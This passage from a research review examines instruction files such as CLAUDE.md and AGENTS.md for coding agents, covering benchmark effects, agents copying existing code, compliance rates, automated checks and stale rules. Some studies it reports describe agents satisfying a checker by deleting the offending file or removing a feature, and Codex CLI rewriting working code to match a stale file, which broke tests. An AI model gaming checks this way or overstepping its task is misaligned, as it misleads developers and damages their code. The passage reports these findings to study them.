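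The title comes from that later experiment. Zhang and colleagues removed the 18 rules one at a time. Removing any one of three rules lowered results by more than 5 points, and all three were prohibitions, such as not refactoring unrelated code. Removing any one of four others raised results by more than 5 points, and all four were positive instructions, such as handling edge cases. The other 11 made little difference. The largest effect, 20 points for the rule against refactoring, has a p-value of 0.016, which is unremarkable across 18 tests. The pattern also disappears if the cut-off is 10 points instead of 5.

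The advice to prefer prohibitions is therefore a reasonable guess. A capable model hardly needs a reminder to handle edge cases, but a rule against touching unrelated files limits what it may do. SWE-bench also rewards small fixes, which gives such prohibitions an advantage they might lose on tasks that need large changes.

The experiment did not test whether a project's own facts help agents. Project-specific rules made up 65% of the 25,532 rules that Zhang and colleagues collected from GitHub, but they left these out of the curated set, and the random files came from unrelated projects. No agent therefore received a rule like the bookshop's one about packed orders.

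### Files refined on practice bugs

*Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) reports the clearest gain from an instruction file on ordinary bug fixes. The file starts as a generated summary of the repository and some general advice. A model then invents ten practice bugs for that repository, attempts each one in a single reply, judges the attempts and proposes edits to the file. After three to five rounds, the file is at most 3,000 characters long.

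An agent using the small open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in each of four trials. It resolved 25.5% of tasks without a file, 28.3% with the starting file and 33.0% with the refined one. The order was the same in every trial, and the refined file's 7.5-point gain over no file is far larger than chance would produce.

Splitting the resolve rate into two parts helps show where the gain came from. The first part is how often an agent produces a gradable patch, meaning a change that applies cleanly to the code and lets the tests run. The second is how often those patches pass the tests.

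| | Tasks with a gradable patch | Share of those that pass | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file | 41.7% | 61.0% | 25.5% |
| Refined file | 56.2% | 58.6% | 33.0% |

The whole gain came from the agent producing gradable patches more often, for 14.5 percentage points more tasks with the refined file (first column). Its patches were no more likely to be right, since the small difference in the second column is within chance.

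Shepard and Albrecht think the file helped the agent find the right place to make a change. In many of the 31 tasks that the agent solved consistently only with the refined file, the bug report named something users see, while the fix belonged in an internal module with a different name. This explanation fits poorly with the ETH Zurich result on overviews, and Shepard and Albrecht did not test it by removing the file paths. Some of those paths also look doubtful. One rule written for Django, a web framework, points agents to a test file under `django/core/tests`, but Django keeps its tests in a separate top-level folder.

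Nearly half of the added lines describe procedure, such as reproducing an error before fixing it, and these may have helped more than the rest. Without a file, the agent solved about a quarter of the tasks whether it had 25 steps or 200. With the refined file, it did no better at 25 steps, slightly worse at 50 and clearly better at 200. One would expect this pattern if the file made the agent follow a longer but more productive routine.

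This result may not carry over well to stronger agents. The researchers limited the model to 16,000 tokens of context, so it easily lost track of its work, and current models rarely fail to produce a valid patch. The file refined for Qwen also worked poorly for NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano, a model of similar size, which solved 28.4% of tasks without a file, 27.0% with a file it had refined itself and 13.2% with Qwen's. Given Qwen's file, Nemotron wrote long analyses of what it would do and often never ran the commands.

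### Facts the model does not have

Instruction files have raised success most when agents work with library features newer than the model's training data. Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, tested agents on such features in Next.js 16. According to Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, placing an 8-kilobyte index of the documentation in AGENTS.md brought the pass rate to 100%. Providing the same documentation as a skill, which the model has to choose to load, brought it to at most 79%, and did no better than providing no documentation unless the prompt explicitly told the agent to use the skill.

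Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations*, updated in March 2026, gives results for 12 models on 21 tasks. The average success rate rose from 64% without the bundled documentation to 88% with it. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 71% to 100%, and Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, from 19% to 52%. According to a footnote, the figures with documentation show additional tasks that passed, so they may leave out tasks that the documentation made worse. Vercel, which makes Next.js, also has an interest in showing that agents work well with its product. Even so, gains this large are hard to explain by chance, and the documentation is the obvious cause.

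Private facts about a company's code are a similar case. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026), the Agentic AI Foundation's advice on the format, starts from the mixed results of the ETH Zurich and Lulla studies. It recommends asking of each line whether knowing it would change what the agent does. One example is Kubo, a file-sharing program written in Go. Its AGENTS.md directs agents to run `make build` because the usual command, `go build`, leaves out settings the program needs. An experienced Go programmer would get this wrong on the first attempt. By the same test, the bookshop's file should include the rule about packed orders and the word "voided", and could drop "write clean code".

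Few tests cover instructions that state facts a model could neither find nor already know, because benchmarks of public Python projects contain few such facts. Khatri calls the effect of these instructions an open question. The benchmark results therefore mostly concern overviews, general advice and testing commands, and give little reason to leave out facts that only the team knows.

### Why the studies disagree

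| Study | Main models | Tasks | Effect of a file on tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two smaller models | 300 and 138 | −2 to +2.4 points |
| Lulla and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | 124 | Not measured |
| Khatri | Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 | 15 and 17 | +2 points and −2 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Opus 4.6 | 58, preselected | +7 to +14 points |
| Shepard and Albrecht | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 500 | +7.5 points |

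Part of the disagreement isn't a real conflict, since a file can make runs faster without making the code more correct. How a file affects effort also depends on the tasks. Lulla and colleagues used small changes that took a minute or two, and a file containing the information the agent needs first can save a good part of that time.

Another cause is that an instruction file doesn't change whether the agent solves most benchmark tasks. In a pilot, Zhang and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 always solved 47% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and never solved 27%, whatever the file contained. To find tasks where a file could matter, they ran all 500 three times without one and kept the 58 that the agent solved once or twice. This selection makes effects easier to see but also makes them look larger. Their best result, a gain of 13.8 percentage points, is eight extra tasks out of 58. If the other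 tasks would not change, as they assume, the gain over all 500 is 1.6 points, which is close to the small effects that the ETH Zurich team measured on unselected tasks.

The borderline tasks also differ between agents. Of the 15 tasks that both of Khatri's agents attempted, six were borderline for only one agent. A researcher who chooses tasks that are borderline for Codex may therefore find that Claude Code always solves or always fails them, and conclude that the file has no effect.

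### How many tasks a fair test needs

The last cause is sample size. Suppose the bookshop's developers restore 100 finished tasks and run an agent on each one with and without their CLAUDE.md. With the file, the agent solves 15 tasks that it otherwise fails and fails 5 that it otherwise solves, a net gain of 10 percentage points.

Agents vary from run to run, however, so even a useless file would seem to fix some tasks and break others. If 20 results change by chance, the net gain behaves like the sum of 20 coin tosses, each worth plus or minus one. Its standard deviation is the square root of 20, or about 4.5 tasks. A result is conventionally significant if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, which here means about 9 tasks, so a gain of 10 is just significant.

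Even if the true effect of the file is 10 points, though, the measured gain will vary between experiments and will pass the threshold only about 60% of the time. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power. For that, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard deviations from zero, which is 1.96 to reach the threshold plus 0.84 so that the measured gain passes it 80% of the time.

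With n tasks, of which a share d change their result, the standard deviation of the measured effect is √(d/n). Setting the effect equal to 2.8 times this and solving for n gives

n ≈ 7.84 × d / effect²

Detecting an effect of 10 percentage points takes 157 tasks if 20% of results change, and between 118 and 196 tasks if 15% to 25% change. Khatri found about the same range, 120 to 200 tasks, by simulation.

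Khatri's own experiment had 17 tasks and, according to the simulation, would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. He calculates that any difference between conditions is below 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, but cautions that these are not firm bounds. Most tasks passed every time or failed every time, so the differences between conditions were mostly zero, which makes the data look more precise than they are. Judging by his figures, repeating each task more often would help, although he says it barely does. Going from 3 to 10 repeats raises the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%. Adding tasks would still be better, because 17 tasks from three projects are a poor guide to other projects, however often each task is repeated.

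By the same formula, the ETH Zurich result for developers' files is inconclusive. Four agents on 138 tasks give 552 comparisons. If a fifth of the results change, the standard deviation is 1.9 points, so the observed gain of 2.4 points is 1.3 standard deviations from zero. The data fit no effect about as well as a gain of 5 points. Detecting a true gain of 2.4 points with 80% power would take about 2,700 comparisons, or more if the agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

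### Newer models

Nearly all of these results come from models released before autumn 2026, and repeating the experiments on the same benchmark would no longer show much about whether the files help. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that the best resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% in December 2025 to 97% by September 2026. An instruction file could raise that score by at most 3 points. A useful rerun would need harder tasks, or tasks that depend on information found only in the file.

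*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) is the closest thing to a rerun on late-2026 models. Codex CLI's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without a rules file to 67.7% with one, because two of the rules conflicted on those tasks. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

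## Do agents follow written design rules or copy the existing code?

A coding agent can learn a program's design from written sources, which include architecture notes, rules about which module may use which, and architecture decision records. It can also learn from precedent, meaning the way existing code already does something. Precedent shows what earlier programmers chose but seldom why. An agent that opens the bookshop's orders module can see that refunds go through a queue, but the reason is only in the two-year-old note. Without that note, the agent cannot know whether the queue prevents a real problem or reflects one programmer's taste.

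Most projects have far more existing code to copy than written design rules to follow. Architectural decision records in their current form date back to Michael Nygard, who proposed keeping them in version control, according to *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026). *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) reports that about half of the repositories that use these records have only one to five.

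### Agents copy the nearest code

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, measured how strongly existing code and written rules influence agents. They built a small Python web service for managing tasks and projects. It has three endpoints (addresses that other programs send requests to) for creating, updating and listing tasks, and three more for projects, each in its own file. Agents had to add an endpoint that returns a single task.

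The new endpoint can return the task's identifier as a number, `1`, or as a string, `"1"`. Both work and pass the hidden tests, so the agent can choose either. The researchers set up six such choices and ran each condition 15 times per agent, for a total of 5,625 runs. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and Codex CLI with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol.

In the first stage, the researchers deleted the six existing endpoints so that agents had nothing to copy. The agents made the default choice below in 359 of 360 runs.

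| Choice | Default of all four agents | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Number | String |
| Field names | `project_id` | `projectId` |
| Response | Plain object | Object wrapped in a `data` field |
| Yes/no fields | `completed` | `is_completed` |
| Missing task | Endpoint returns the error itself | Endpoint raises an error that central code handles |
| Priority labels | Dictionary lookup | Chain of `if` statements |

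Zhu and colleagues point out that each default is the most direct way to write the code in Python. The alternatives add something the task does not require, so an agent needs a reason from outside the task to choose one.

In the second stage they put the endpoints back. When all six used the opposite of the agents' default, agents copied the existing code in 359 of 360 runs. The request in this stage included an instruction to follow the existing conventions, without naming any, as many contribution guides do. The result therefore reflects both imitation and obedience to that instruction, and agents might copy somewhat less without it.

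Real code is rarely so consistent, so the researchers also mixed the two styles. Agents adopted the designated alternative in 21% of runs when one of the three task files used it, 49% when two did, and 96% when all three did. When all three project files used it and the task files did not, agents adopted it in only 4% of runs. In the 45 runs where Sonnet chose an identifier format and some project files disagreed with the task files, the project files were always in its context. It discussed the mismatch in 22 of those runs, and it still followed the task files every time. The project files differ from the task files in both subject and location, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

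The choice of file sometimes mattered more than the number of files. Sonnet copied `projectId` in 11 of 15 runs when the only example was in the endpoint that lists tasks, and in none when both of the other task files used it. GPT-6 Sol used string identifiers in either none or all of its 15 runs, depending on which files held the two examples. Opus showed no clear effect of placement. Where placement mattered, the list endpoint was usually the influential file. Zhu and colleagues do not explain why, but it is the only one of the three task files that reads tasks without changing them, so it is the closest model for the new endpoint.

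Agents also favoured nearby code in four open-source services written in Python, Go and TypeScript. All 945 working, classifiable solutions handled errors the way the neighbouring code did, and 355 of 417 followed it on whether to wrap responses. Most of the exceptions came from Sonnet, which never wrapped a response in 30 runs on the Go project, although all the neighbouring code did.

### A written rule overrides precedent

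In the third stage, all six endpoints used one style, but the researchers wanted the other. They tested both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol on two of the choices, identifiers and wrapped responses, with four versions of the request.

| Guidance in the request | Runs that worked and used the wanted style, of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A code example | 38 |
| A written rule | 59 |
| Both | 60 |

The rule for identifiers was "Serialize task identifiers as strings in the new endpoint", followed by a sentence that gave it priority over the existing endpoints. The code example showed the same serialization in a line of Python. GPT-6 Sol followed the example every time, but Sonnet ignored it in all 15 of its runs on identifiers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an example is one more precedent competing with those already in the code, whereas a rule with a stated priority resolves the conflict.

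The rule worked equally well from CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, with 60 successes in 60 runs. In the open-source projects, it raised the number of successes from 0 to 117 out of 120. These are some of the largest effects in research on instruction files, and they come from a case where the file contains something the agent could not have guessed. But they concern one small decision in a short task. Every rule also included the sentence about precedence, so a rule consisting only of "use strings" might do worse.

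Suppose the bookshop's warehouse adopts order numbers that contain letters, and the team wants new endpoints to return them as strings. Converting one old endpoint as a model for agents might have no effect, especially if it is in another module. Adding a sentence to CLAUDE.md that names the new format, with an instruction to prefer it to the existing code, should work almost every time. The team then has to keep that sentence correct, because Xu and Wu found that agents also tend to obey a rule that no longer matches the code.

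### Decision records remain untested

No published experiment appears to have given coding agents the same tasks with and without a project's decision records. The closest studies use the records for other purposes. *Context Matters* (Gupta, 2026) had language models write new records for 750 open-source repositories, and found that showing them the last three to five records gave the best balance of quality and cost. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* tested whether models can spot code that breaks a recorded decision. The models do this well when the decision is visible in the code and less well when it depends on knowledge from elsewhere.

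Zhu and colleagues' rules resemble decision records with the reasons left out. Agents followed them anyway, so the reasons seem unnecessary when a rule covers the case exactly. They should matter more when it does not. For example, if the bookshop starts selling gift cards, a rule that card refunds must use the queue leaves open how to handle gift-card refunds. An agent that knows the queue exists to prevent paying twice could work out the answer. This is a good argument for keeping the reasons, but nobody has tested it yet.

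### Many written rules do not describe the code

A written rule can also conflict with the existing code because it describes the design the team wants. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects against their code. They looked at 41,090 claims about file and folder locations and 184 rules about which parts of a program may import other parts or libraries.

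The claims about locations were mostly right. A script could not find about 5% of the paths, but a manual check of 180 of these found that many were examples, generated files or other false alarms. The estimated share of real errors is 2.2%, compared with 3.5% for README files. Slightly more than half of the errors had been there from the start, for instance because someone described a folder that the team never created.

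The dependency rules were much less accurate. Ghimire and Damian confirmed that the code already broke 33 of the 184 rules (18%) on the day they were written. The true share is probably higher, because their checker missed violations of 5 out of 40 rules that it had passed. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. The code later came to follow almost none of these rules, and it broke only four of the rules it had followed at first.

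Many of the broken rules describe a migration. One project told agents not to use the interface library Material UI and added that the team was removing it. The number of imports then fell from 132 to 74. Another project banned Go's standard JSON library from its business code, which imported it 107 times both when the rule appeared and at the end of the study, so an agent working there has 107 existing examples that contradict the rule.

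A person would ask a colleague whether to follow the rule or the existing code. For an agent, Ghimire and Damian recommend writing down the target design, the current exceptions and the direction of change. Zhu and colleagues' results support this, since their successful rules also told the agent what to do about existing code that conflicted with them. The bookshop could write: "New code must not query the database from the order page. Some older pages still do. Do not copy them."

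Ghimire and Damian also compared commits that showed traces of an agent with other commits. The agents' commits broke a dependency rule 0.29% of the time, and the others 0.16%. There were 14 violations in total, so the difference could easily be chance.

### Contribution rules that agents miss

Agents sometimes fail to connect a rule in the repository with their task. The contribution guide of Jinja, a Python library for generating text from templates, requires a changelog entry with every code change. In *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.5 Flash extend one of Jinja's functions. The model wrote the code, tests and documentation and passed all 171 functional checks, but it did not update the changelog.

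The tool RepoNorm collects design rules before any task begins. It extracts explicit rules from contribution guides, settings and existing instructions, and infers others from patterns in the code. In Jinja, for example, several functions that pick one element from a list return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. RepoNorm's first version of the rule covers every function that reduces a list to a single value. It then narrows the rule to functions that select an element, because `sum` returns zero for an empty list and `join` returns an empty string. The agent receives the verified rules as pages arranged by the folders they apply to.

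He and colleagues tested the pages on 121 tasks from six Python projects, using three small, fast models. Their compliance score is the average share of applicable rules that the agent's change satisfied.

| Model | All rules, without and with RepoNorm | Contribution rules only, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.6% → 72.6% | 33.8% → 49.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 63.9% → 68.7% | 32.2% → 43.4% |
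| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.6% → 63.4% | 25.3% → 33.3% |

With RepoNorm, agents followed more of the rules about tests, changelogs, documentation and style. Their compliance with rules about program behavior hardly changed, because they already followed about nine in ten of them. The share of tasks they solved also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, but these differences are not statistically significant. Generated documentation that explains how a codebase works did not consistently improve compliance, which fits the ETH Zurich finding that overviews add little.

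Even with RepoNorm, at most 10 of the 121 changes worked and satisfied every applicable rule. In a sample of the rules RepoNorm collected, 14% were wrong. The experiment also didn't test the simplest alternative, a one-line reminder about changelogs in AGENTS.md. Such a reminder might have produced much of the same gain, and a team can write one as soon as it notices that changelog entries are missing.

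### How often agents follow the rules they have

Zhu and colleagues' agents obeyed a rule 98% of the time. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, found a much lower rate in ordinary work. They collected 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex from 268 GitHub repositories, along with the instruction files in force at the time. They then used a language model to turn the instructions into scripts that check commits. Of these instructions, 2,053 had both a usable script and at least one commit to check.

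Compliance averaged 59.8% across instructions, but few instructions were near that average. Agents followed some instructions (54.4%) in every commit and others (37.3%) in none. They complied more often with instructions about implementation details (63.6%) than with those about testing (49.2%). Compliance with instructions about architecture averaged 38.2%, but there were only 40 of them, and the difference from other categories could be due to chance.

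The measurements are rough. Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of the scripts and judged that 71% checked what the instruction required. The most common fault was treating an example in the file as the requirement. Such a script fails nearly every commit, so some of the instructions that agents "never" followed may be ones that the scripts checked incorrectly. Other scripts report success when they find nothing to check, which raises the measured rate of compliance. Half of the instructions had three or fewer commits to check. Voria and colleagues consider their figure for disobedience a minimum, but the scripts' errors could make it too high or too low.

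A controlled experiment avoids these problems by using a rule that a script can check perfectly. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. He ran 1,650 sessions on two TypeScript projects, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. Without the instruction, no agent wrote the comment. With it, Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to roughly two thirds of functions, and the layout of the configuration files made no detectable difference.

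| What varied | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Five positions, top to bottom | Between 61.8% and 67.7% |
| Number of instruction files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| A contradictory rule in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

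The data favour no effect over an effect by about 10 to 1 for file length and 19 to 1 for contradiction. For position and number of files, they rule out only differences larger than about 6 points. This weakens the case for the common 200-line limit, at least for getting agents to follow a single clear rule. It doesn't show whether agents can follow 200 rules as well as one, because McMillan padded his longer files with ordinary project guidance and did not measure its effect.

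Compliance did fall as agents wrote more code. Each additional function in a session lowered the odds of adding the comment by 5.6% on average. At that rate, an agent with an 80% chance of complying would have about a 69% chance ten functions later. The decline was uneven, and agents that missed the comment typically first did so at the fourth function. McMillan noticed the pattern only after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

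The task mattered more than any feature of the files. Agents added the comment to 71.3% of functions when building a new dashboard, but to only 45.1% when reorganising an existing sidebar. McMillan warns against concluding from two tasks that editing is harder than writing. But only the sidebar task had agents working among existing functions that lacked the comment, so they may have copied that code instead of following the rule. Zhu and colleagues' agents had to depart from existing code only once per run, whereas an agent reorganising the sidebar had to do so about 17 times.

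### When a check should replace a sentence

Following a rule 60% or even 90% of the time is not enough when the rule protects customers' money, so teams can enforce such rules with a program that checks the code. A linter searches source code for forbidden patterns without running it. A type check verifies that each value is of the declared kind, such as a number or a string. Continuous integration runs checks like these on a server for every proposed change, so nobody can merge a change that fails.

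Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, compared rules in prose with automatic checks on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. He had models write an AGENTS.md for each project from its existing guides and settings, and then turn the rules into 788 checks. GPT-5.2 worked in three conditions, with these results:

- With AGENTS.md alone, 67.0% of its final changes violated no rule.
- With a second model, Claude Opus 4.5, reviewing its work against the file, 50.3% violated no rule.
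- With the automatic checks, 88.3% violated no rule.

The same checks supplied the feedback and measured the outcome, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. People who examined a sample of the reported violations agreed with only 83% of them. The resolve rate is better evidence because the hidden tests are independent of the checks. It was 57.3% with the checks and 53.0% without them, a difference slightly larger than chance would usually produce. Enforcing the rules at least did not make the agent worse at fixing bugs, although the median task took 240 seconds instead of 185.

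Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, used newer models and harder rules. She planted 31 defects, such as a database module that imports a web page or a new command without its required test, in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Claude Code either reviewed each pull request alone or received a checker's findings, which included where each violation was and what the repair should achieve. A repair counted as good if it fixed the violation and the code compiled and kept its feature. With the checker's findings, the share of runs with a good repair rose from 26% to 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 46% to 90% for Sonnet 5.5 and from 45% to 93% for Fable 5.1.

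Working alone, all three models repaired nearly every defect that was visible in the code. They struggled with rules they could not infer from the code, and the largest model did no better than the medium one. The models therefore failed mostly because they did not know the rules, which a checker supplies. A clear sentence in CLAUDE.md might have supplied them too, but Wynter, whose company sells the checker, did not test that.

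Not every rule suits a check. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns users' corrections into lasting rules, and it sorts them in a way that teams can borrow. If a program can compute whether someone has followed a rule, the system writes a program. If the rule needs interpretation, a model judges it. A rule that is clear but has no reliable check stays in prose, and the system drops a rule that remains ambiguous. Applied to the bookshop, this gives:

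| Rule | Best place for it |
|---|---|
| The order page must not query the database | Linter, run again in continuous integration |
| Order numbers are strings | Type check |
| Never run the full test suite locally | Hook that blocks the command |
| Every change of state belongs in the audit log | Test, or review by a model |
| Prefer the wording that customers use | Prose |
| Write clean code | Nowhere |

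A team that adds a check to an old project will probably find that existing code fails it, judging by Ghimire and Damian's 18% figure. Sharma's tool can limit its checks to changed lines, so the team can stop new violations without first cleaning up the old code.

### Error messages as instructions

A failed check also gives the agent text to act on while it is working on the faulty code, which avoids the decline that McMillan saw over long sessions. Sharma deliberately designs his checks to do this. For example, the instructions for the code editor VS Code forbid the command `npm run compile`. When an agent tries it, the check blocks the command, quotes the rule and directs the agent to the output of the build task instead. A bare "permission denied" would leave the agent to look for a way around the block.

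Developers need to be careful about what a checker's message asks for, because agents sometimes satisfy a check in ways nobody wanted. In Wynter's experiment, the simplest way to remove a violation was often to delete the new file that contained it. Fable 5.1 did this in 17 of 125 runs when the checker reported only rule violations, and in none when it also reported missing files. Some agents still removed a feature while leaving its file in place. Agents may also assume that the checker has found every problem. In one pull request, four calls to a function were wrong and the checker reported only one. Haiku fixed only that call in four of five runs, although it had fixed all four in every run without the checker.

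The bookshop's linter could therefore print: "`orders/cancel.py`, line 14, calls the payment company directly. Refunds must go through the queue, because a direct call can pay a customer twice. Use `queue_refund(order)`, keep the cancel button working, and look for other direct calls." An agent that had never opened the note about the queue would then see the rule, the reason for it and how to fix the code.

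## What happens when the documentation is out of date?

The bookshop's rule about the refund queue helps agents only while refunds go through the queue. If the team replaces the queue and nobody edits CLAUDE.md, every later session still loads the old rule. A stale instruction is a line like this one, which was correct until a change to the code made it wrong.

### How common stale instructions are

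Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran a checker built for README files on 612 instruction files from 356 public repositories. The checker extracts the names of functions, files, scripts and libraries from each instruction file. It flags a name as stale if the name appears in the source code from the day the instruction file was first committed but not in the current code. It flagged 230 of 18,048 names (1.27%), in 82 repositories (23.0%).

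The 23.0% is a rough figure. One of the researchers inspected 50 flagged names by hand and judged 32 of them stale. Most of the others were ordinary words the checker had mistaken for code. But the method also misses anything developers added to the file after its first commit. Most affected repositories had only one or two flagged names.

Ghimire and Damian followed 44,732 correct statements about file locations through the projects' histories, for a median of 1.7 months each. In that time 2.6% became wrong because the file or folder moved or disappeared. These became wrong a median of 20 days after they were written, perhaps because the team was still reorganising the code. Developers or their agents corrected or removed 61% of the stale statements, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The other 39% were still in place at the end of the study, a median of 59 days after they became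 wrong. Teams that don't fix a stale path when they change the code seem unlikely to fix it later.

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) reports a much higher figure from a snapshot of 452 of the most-starred repositories on GitHub. In the median instruction file that names paths, between 9.5% and 22% of the paths do not exist, depending on how one interprets a reference. Gholinejad, who publishes a tool for keeping such files current, cautions that a missing path is not necessarily a wrong instruction. In Ghimire and Damian's manual check, only 42% of the missing paths they inspected were real errors.

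Even a low error rate matters when a task depends on many statements. In Gholinejad's model, each statement is stale with probability s, independently of the others, and a change relies on k of them. The chance that at least one is stale is 1 − (1 − s)^k. With Ghimire and Damian's estimated error rate of 2.2% and ten statements, the chance is 20%. But errors cluster in practice. The checker found every path in 72% of Ghimire and Damian's projects, so most teams face a lower risk than the formula gives and a few face a much higher one.

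### Agents follow the file when the code disagrees

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) were the first to show how agents handle such a conflict, in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*. They built a repository where the working code did the opposite of what a written engineering standard required. For example, the standard required whole cents for money, but the code divided amounts into fractions. Agents followed the standard on every contested decision in all 39 trials. They still followed it when the researchers swapped the two, so that the standard required the worse practice and the code showed the better one. This means the agents were not simply choosing the better practice.

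In a further comparison, a wrong standard was worse than none. Agents chose the better form in 100% of decisions with a correct standard, in 33% with no standard and only good code to learn from, and in 0% with a standard that required the worse form. The 33% is much lower than the near-perfect copying that Zhu and colleagues observed, but they had asked agents to follow existing conventions, which may account for some of the gap.

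Xu and Wu tested newer models in October 2026, running Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. In each of their 40 Python projects, the instruction file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another, such as `print` versus logging. Each requested feature involved four or five such choices, drawn from 16 kinds. For each kind, the file prescribed one option in some projects and the opposite option in others, so a model's own preference could not explain the result.

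In the 160 runs without the remedy, 90.1% of choices followed the instruction file and 4.2% followed the code. The remedy was one extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices following the file, no extra sentence | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Choices following the code, no extra sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Choices following the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |
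| Runs reporting the conflict, no extra sentence | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs rewriting existing code, no extra sentence | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

Claude Code noticed the conflict between the file and the code almost every time and followed the file anyway. One of its final replies listed existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code needed correcting. A developer who reads such a reply at least learns that the two disagree. Codex CLI rarely mentioned the conflict, and in a quarter of its runs it changed working code to match the file. These runs removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20 runs.

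The exceptions were money and configuration settings, where Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices. Xu and Wu do not explain this. Claude Code may have followed the code more often for money because storing it inconsistently breaks a program's calculations, whereas mixing `print` and logging does not.

### Why the file wins

Xu and Wu attribute the result to the instruction hierarchy, since the model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. The file's wording adds to the problem, because a line like "Use print() for progress messages" is phrased as a command even if its author was only describing the code at the time. It still reads as a command after the code changes and the description is no longer true.

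The effect does not depend on Claude Code's emphatic preamble to the file. Codex CLI adds no such text and followed the file more often than Claude Code did.

The explanation fits the data, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the stale rule always came from the instruction file. A direct test would put the same rule in an ordinary document that the agent opens with a tool, where it would rank no higher than the code. If agents still obeyed it, the commanding tone would be the more likely cause. Mohammadi and colleagues also do not establish whether agents respond to a document's authority, its form or the reading order.

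### A one-sentence remedy, and what it does to a migration

Xu and Wu added a sentence for cases where a repository's documentation and code disagree. It instructs the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and to list every inconsistency in its final reply. With this instruction, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the share of runs that passed the tests rose from 89.4% to 100%. No agent rewrote existing code, and both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs.

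The sentence has a drawback that the experiment could not show. Every project in the study had a file prescribing one convention and code that uniformly used another. A team that decides today to move from `print` to logging, and writes that down, leaves its repository in the same state. An agent cannot tell from the rule's text whether the rule is outdated or newer than the code. Following the file is a mistake if the rule is outdated and correct if it is new, and adding the sentence reverses both outcomes.

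Suppose the bookshop's team has just added its rule that new endpoints return order numbers as strings, and a developer has Xu and Wu's sentence in a personal CLAUDE.md. The agent opens the existing endpoints, sees that they all return numbers, and writes the new one to do the same. It mentions the inconsistency in its final reply, but by then it has written the code the wrong way.

Nearly all the broken import rules that Ghimire and Damian found had been broken since the day someone wrote them, so the sentence would probably block planned changes more often than it corrected outdated instructions. Nobody has made the same count for coding style rules.

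One solution is to state the priority in the migration rule itself, as Zhu and colleagues did. The bookshop could write, "Return order numbers as strings in new endpoints, even though the existing ones return numbers." An agent that also has the personal sentence then has two conflicting instructions. It would probably follow the project's rule, which is more specific and comes later in the context, but nobody has tested the combination.

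The commit history is another way to tell the cases apart, because a stale rule is older than the code that contradicts it, while a rule that sets a target is newer. An agent can look up both dates with Git, but whether agents would do so reliably if told to is also untested.

### The test command that ran no tests

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied a different kind of error, in which an instruction names a place that no longer exists. They found three such lines in active open-source projects. Each had been correct until the code moved, and each survived every later edit of its file:

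- In pyflow, a framework for analysing Python programs, a command runs one group of tests from their old folder.
- In aghub, a Rust project, a procedure for adding an agent begins in a folder that has since moved to a separate package.
- In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, a line names the file that used to hold a central interface.

The researchers prepared 22 bugs that the projects' own tests detect. They had Claude Code try to fix each one under three conditions: with the documentation line out of date, corrected, or removed. They ran Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with five to seven repeats, for a total of 732 runs in November 2026.

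In one pyflow task, the bug was a reversed condition. Sonnet found and fixed it with one search, one read and one edit, whichever version of the documentation line it had. The runs differed only when the agent checked the fix. The stale line gave the command `pytest tests/ifds`, but the tests had moved to `tests/analysis/ifds` in July, so pytest found nothing to run and exited with an error.

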